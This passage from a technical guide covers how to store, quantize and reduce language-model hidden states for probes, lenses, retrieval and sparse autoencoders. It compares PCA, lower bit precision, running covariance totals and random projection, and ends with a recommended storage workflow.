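The matrix to invert has one row and one column per example, so 500 examples need a 500 × 500 matrix however wide the hidden states are. The result is exactly the full-width probe. With a small dataset, it may be worth reducing dimensions to limit overfitting, but not to save computing time.

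### Lenses that read hidden states as words

A lens turns a hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, which estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The simplest lens passes the state straight to the model's final normalisation and unembedding. A trained lens first multiplies the state by a learned *d* × *d* matrix and adds a learned vector of length *d*, where *d* is the width of the hidden state. It therefore has *d*² + *d* parameters, or 16.8 million at width 4,096.

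Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, wanted 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B, whose width is 8,192. Lenses with full matrices would have had 32 billion parameters, almost half as many as the model itself, and training them would have required 388 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser data. The researchers reduced the lens instead of the hidden state. They wrote its matrix as

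L = I + (α/r)BA,

where A has *r* rows and *d* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and α is a fixed scale. This leaves 2*dr* + *d* parameters. With *r* = 64, the 482 lenses have 0.5 billion parameters and need 6.1 GB. The identity matrix I passes the whole hidden state on to the unembedding, so only the learned correction is limited to 64 dimensions.

On GPT-2, lenses trained with this limit came within 7% of the full lens's error at the last layer. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's own. When Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a full lens and then cut it down to rank 64, its error rose by 54%. Fitting a method under a constraint can thus work much better than imposing the constraint afterwards. Similarly, SliceGPT's components did less damage when researchers fitted them to the already sliced model. The limit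 of 64 raised the error more in earlier layers, and the average over all 12 layers was about 10% higher than the full lens's.

The other main problem in training lenses is the memory needed to score the whole vocabulary at every position, and narrower states would not solve it. Scoring only the 256 most likely tokens cut peak memory on GPT-2 from 16.3 to 4.7 GB but nearly doubled the error in the first four layers.

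### Why distances become less informative

Nearest-neighbour search, clustering and density estimation usually benefit most from reducing the dimensions, because they compare states by distance, and distances become more similar when the variance is spread over many directions.

Take states that follow a normal distribution with variance λⱼ along component *j*. The squared distance between two random states has a mean of 2Σλⱼ and a variance of 8Σλⱼ². Relative to the mean, its standard deviation is

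√(8Σλⱼ²) / (2Σλⱼ) = √(2/PR),

where PR is the participation ratio. With 64 equally strong directions, this is 18%. With 4,096, it is 2.2%. Among 10,000 stored states, the nearest neighbour of a typical new state would be about 30% closer than average in the first case and only about 4% closer in the second.

Irrelevant directions can therefore make a good match hard to find. Suppose only 64 of 4,096 equally strong directions matter for a task, and one of 10,000 stored states matches a new state exactly in those 64. Chance differences in the other 4,032 directions would put about 2,800 unrelated states closer to the new state than the match is. If the researcher measured distance in only the 64 relevant directions, the match would come first. Irrelevant directions affect a linear probe less than they affect an ordinary distance, because training can give them small weights.

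PCA helps here only if the relevant directions have more variance than the others. The severity of the problem depends on the participation ratio, not directly on width, so it can differ greatly between two models of width 4,096. A participation ratio close to 1 is also a problem, because massive activations may then determine most of the distance between hidden states.

Density estimation at full width can also require too many parameters. A Gaussian mixture describes data as a set of overlapping clusters, each with its own mean and covariance. With an unrestricted covariance, one cluster has 8.4 million parameters at width 4,096 and 8,384 at width 128. *PRISM* (2026), which fits such a mixture to hidden states from a model's reasoning steps, first reduces them to 128 components. The main way to keep full width is to restrict each cluster's covariance. Ignoring correlations between entries,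 for example, leaves 8,192 parameters per cluster.

### Retrieval from large stores

The best evidence that reducing dimensions can help a search comes from nearest-neighbour language models. Such a model stores hidden states from earlier text, each paired with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the stored states closest to the current one and mixes the tokens paired with them into its own prediction, giving closer states more weight.

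He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested this on Wikipedia text and on legal text. The Wikipedia store held 103 million states of width 1,024 and took up 200 GB. Searching it reduced the model's speed from 3,847 tokens per second to 277. The table shows the results of reducing the states to 512 principal components.

| Text | Original width | Perplexity, original width | Perplexity, 512 components | Speed-up |
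|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1,024 | 16.65 | 16.40 | 3.6 times |
| Legal | 1,536 | 12.64 | 11.59 | 3.3 times |

Elsewhere the paper gives 12.32 as the perplexity for legal text at original width, which would shrink the gain but not reverse it. On Wikipedia validation data, 256 components also did about as well as the original width. Below 256, perplexity rose sharply, and below 128 the model did worse than with no retrieval.

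However, the improvement doesn't show that the discarded dimensions were noise. The search compressed the stored vectors into codes to save memory and time, which made the distances approximate, and PCA probably helped partly because shorter vectors lose less in this compression. With exact distances at full width, perplexity on Wikipedia was 16.12, better than with 512 components, but the model took more than a second per token. The software also applied a random rotation after PCA, which He and colleagues note may have helped. Whatever the cause, the improvement is useful to someone who needs a fast search.

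*DReSD* (Gritta, Xue and Lampouras, 2025) reduces hidden states much further, from 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions to 64. It uses retrieval to speed up text generation. When a stored state resembles the current one, the system proposes the tokens that followed the stored state, and the language model checks them all in one run. The model accepts only tokens it would have produced itself, so a poor match wastes time but doesn't change the output.

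The 64 components held only 30% to 40% of the variance. The retrieval score, which is 100 if the correct entry always comes first, was 85.5 with 32 components, 93.6 with 64, and 94.2 with both 96 and 128. Generation speed hardly changed beyond 64 components. At 16 bits per number, Gritta and colleagues' store of 30.9 million states would take about 250 GB at width 4,096 and 4 GB at width 64. They did not test full width, so the levelling-off at 96 components doesn't rule out a gain from thousands. But a modest loss in retrieval quality is acceptable here because the model checks every proposal.

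The jailbreak detector of Azov and colleagues also compares each input with stored states, about 64,000 of them per layer. For images, where skipping PCA had done best in validation, searching Gemma 3's full-width states took almost six times as long as running the model on a 1,000-token input. The stored states took up 10.4 GB, compared with about 0.3 GB for the version with 64 components, which was almost as accurate. The 10.4 GB corresponds to 32 bits per number, so storing the states at 16 bits would have halved it without removing any dimensions. The search was exact, and Azov and colleagues point out that an approximate one would be faster.

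### Fewer bits per number

Researchers can make the files smaller by rounding the numbers instead of reducing the dimensions. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, tested both approaches on states from GPT-2. Yeung trained one sparse autoencoder on the original 32-bit states and others on altered copies, with the same data order and random seed. The table gives the share of the first autoencoder's features that reappeared in each of the others. A feature counts as reappearing if its correlation with some feature of the other autoencoder is above 0.9 over the same tokens.

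| Change to the stored states | Features that reappeared |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Smallest possible change to one number in a million | 70.5% |
| Rounded to 16 bits (fp16) | 60.6% |
| Rounded to 16 bits (bf16) | 55.6% |
| Rounded to 4 bits after standardising each entry | about 38% |
| None, but a new random seed for training | 23.0% |
| Rounded to 4 bits with one scale per token | 15.6% |
| PCA | 7.8% |
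| Random projection | 2.8% |

The second row shows that these percentages don't measure lost information directly. Converting the states to fp16 barely changes them, but training a new autoencoder on them still replaced almost 30% of the features, because autoencoder training is unstable. When Yeung gave the fp16 states to the autoencoder already trained on the originals, its features responded almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.99997. For probes and distances, 16 bits should therefore be as good as 32.

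Retraining the autoencoder with a new seed gives a more useful baseline. Standardised 4-bit states changed the autoencoder less than a new seed did, while PCA changed it more. With ten times as much training, the 4-bit states still changed it less than a new seed did, but only slightly. This is good evidence for reducing precision before width when training autoencoders.

PCA did better in a separate test with linear probes, where keeping 256 of GPT-2's 768 components preserved accuracy on one of two tasks. But storing all 768 entries at 4 bits each takes less space (384 bytes per vector, plus a little for the scales) than storing 256 components at 16 bits each (512 bytes).

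Using one scale per token fails because of extreme entries. If the largest entry is 2,000 and the available values are whole multiples of a fixed step, from −7 to 7, the step is about 286 and every entry with a magnitude below 143 becomes zero. The median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B is about 0.2, so almost every entry at such a token would become zero. Excluding these tokens when standardising gives each entry a suitable scale, and the researcher can store the few excluded tokens separately at 16 bits.

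Of the two 16-bit formats, fp16 has smaller rounding errors but can't represent values above 65,504, so researchers should check the largest activation before using it. Bf16 covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers. If the model itself runs in bf16, saving its states in that format loses no precision.

### Running totals instead of stored states

For some analyses, a researcher doesn't have to save any states. While the model runs, the program can keep three totals for each layer: the number of states *n*, their sum Σh, and the sum of their products Σhhᵀ. The mean is μ = Σh/*n*, and the covariance matrix is

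C = (Σhhᵀ − *n*μμᵀ) / (*n* − 1).

A program can compute PCA without storing every state by keeping a count of the states, their sum, and the sum of each state's outer product with itself. These totals give the same principal components as a file with every state, apart from rounding. At width 4,096 and 64 bits per number, they take about 134 MB per layer, or 4.3 GB for 32 layers, however long the text is. If the program also sums the labels and the product of each state and its label, the researcher can fit a ridge regression with any penalty afterwards. Validation examples need their own totals.

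The totals need more than 16 bits because the subtraction in the formula can lose accuracy when the mean is large compared with the variation around it. Keeping only the totals also rules out many later analyses, such as training a logistic probe, looking up an unusual prompt, or removing tokens with massive activations after seeing the result.

### Random projection

Random projection shortens states without fitting anything to the data. It multiplies each state by a matrix with *k* rows and *d* columns, whose entries are independent normal random numbers with variance 1/*k*. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that projections can approximately preserve all the distances within a set of points. In a standard version of their result, some projection keeps every squared distance among *n* points within a factor of 1 ± ε of its original value if

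*k* ≥ 4 ln *n* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For 10,000 points and a distortion of at most 10%, the formula gives about 7,900 dimensions, which is more than the states' original 4,096. Allowing 30% distortion reduces that to about 1,000. The formula doesn't depend on the width *d*, so the guarantee is more useful for wider states.

The bound holds for even the worst of about 50 million pairs. For a single pair, the typical error in the squared distance is √(2/*k*) with *k* dimensions, or 4.4% with 1,024. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the distances differ. In the example with 4,096 equally strong directions, squared distances varied by only 2.2%, so an error of 4.4% would scramble the order of the neighbours.

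Random projection doesn't favour high-variance directions as PCA does, and it works equally well on text that differs from the sample, so it is safer than PCA for rare properties if only distances matter. But although it approximately preserves distances, it makes features that are separate in the model's 4,096 dimensions interfere more with one another. Two perpendicular directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*k* after projection to *k* dimensions, which is 0.03 with 1,024 dimensions and 0.125 with 64. This interference may be one reason why so few of Yeung's autoencoder features reappeared.

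### A workflow for saving and reducing states

1. Work out the size of the collection before running the model. Choose positions and layers that suit the planned analyses, and save a few extra layers if there is room, since the best layer is hard to predict.
2. Run a few hundred prompts first, to find any massive tokens and check that the largest values fit the number format.
3. Save the raw states at the precision the model used. Store the text, token positions, layer numbers and exact model version with them, so that someone can generate the states again or add to them.
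4. If the files are too large, drop positions and layers that no planned analysis needs. Then reduce the number of bits, with a separate scale for each entry. Reduce the width last.
5. Apply PCA to a copy, and use validation data to choose *k* or no PCA.
6. Record the mean, the components, their variances, any scaling, and which examples the fit used. At 32 bits, 64 components of width 4,096 take about 1 MB per layer. Without the mean and components, nobody can convert a new state into the same coordinates or map a probe's direction back to full width.

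A random projection needs similar records. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a procedure for image generators that saves the states of a subset of tokens at every sixth generation step and projects each state to 1,024 dimensions. The procedure also stores the projection matrix and the list of selected tokens.

If there isn't enough storage for the raw states, the researcher has to reduce them during extraction. It then helps to save each state's original length and the length of the part that PCA removed, which adds only two numbers per state. An unusually large removed part suggests that the components don't suit that text. It also helps to keep a random 1% of the states at full width, which would take 13 GB in the largest example above. If enough of those states have labels, the researcher can later compare probes on the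 raw and reduced versions to estimate how much the reduction lowered probe performance.
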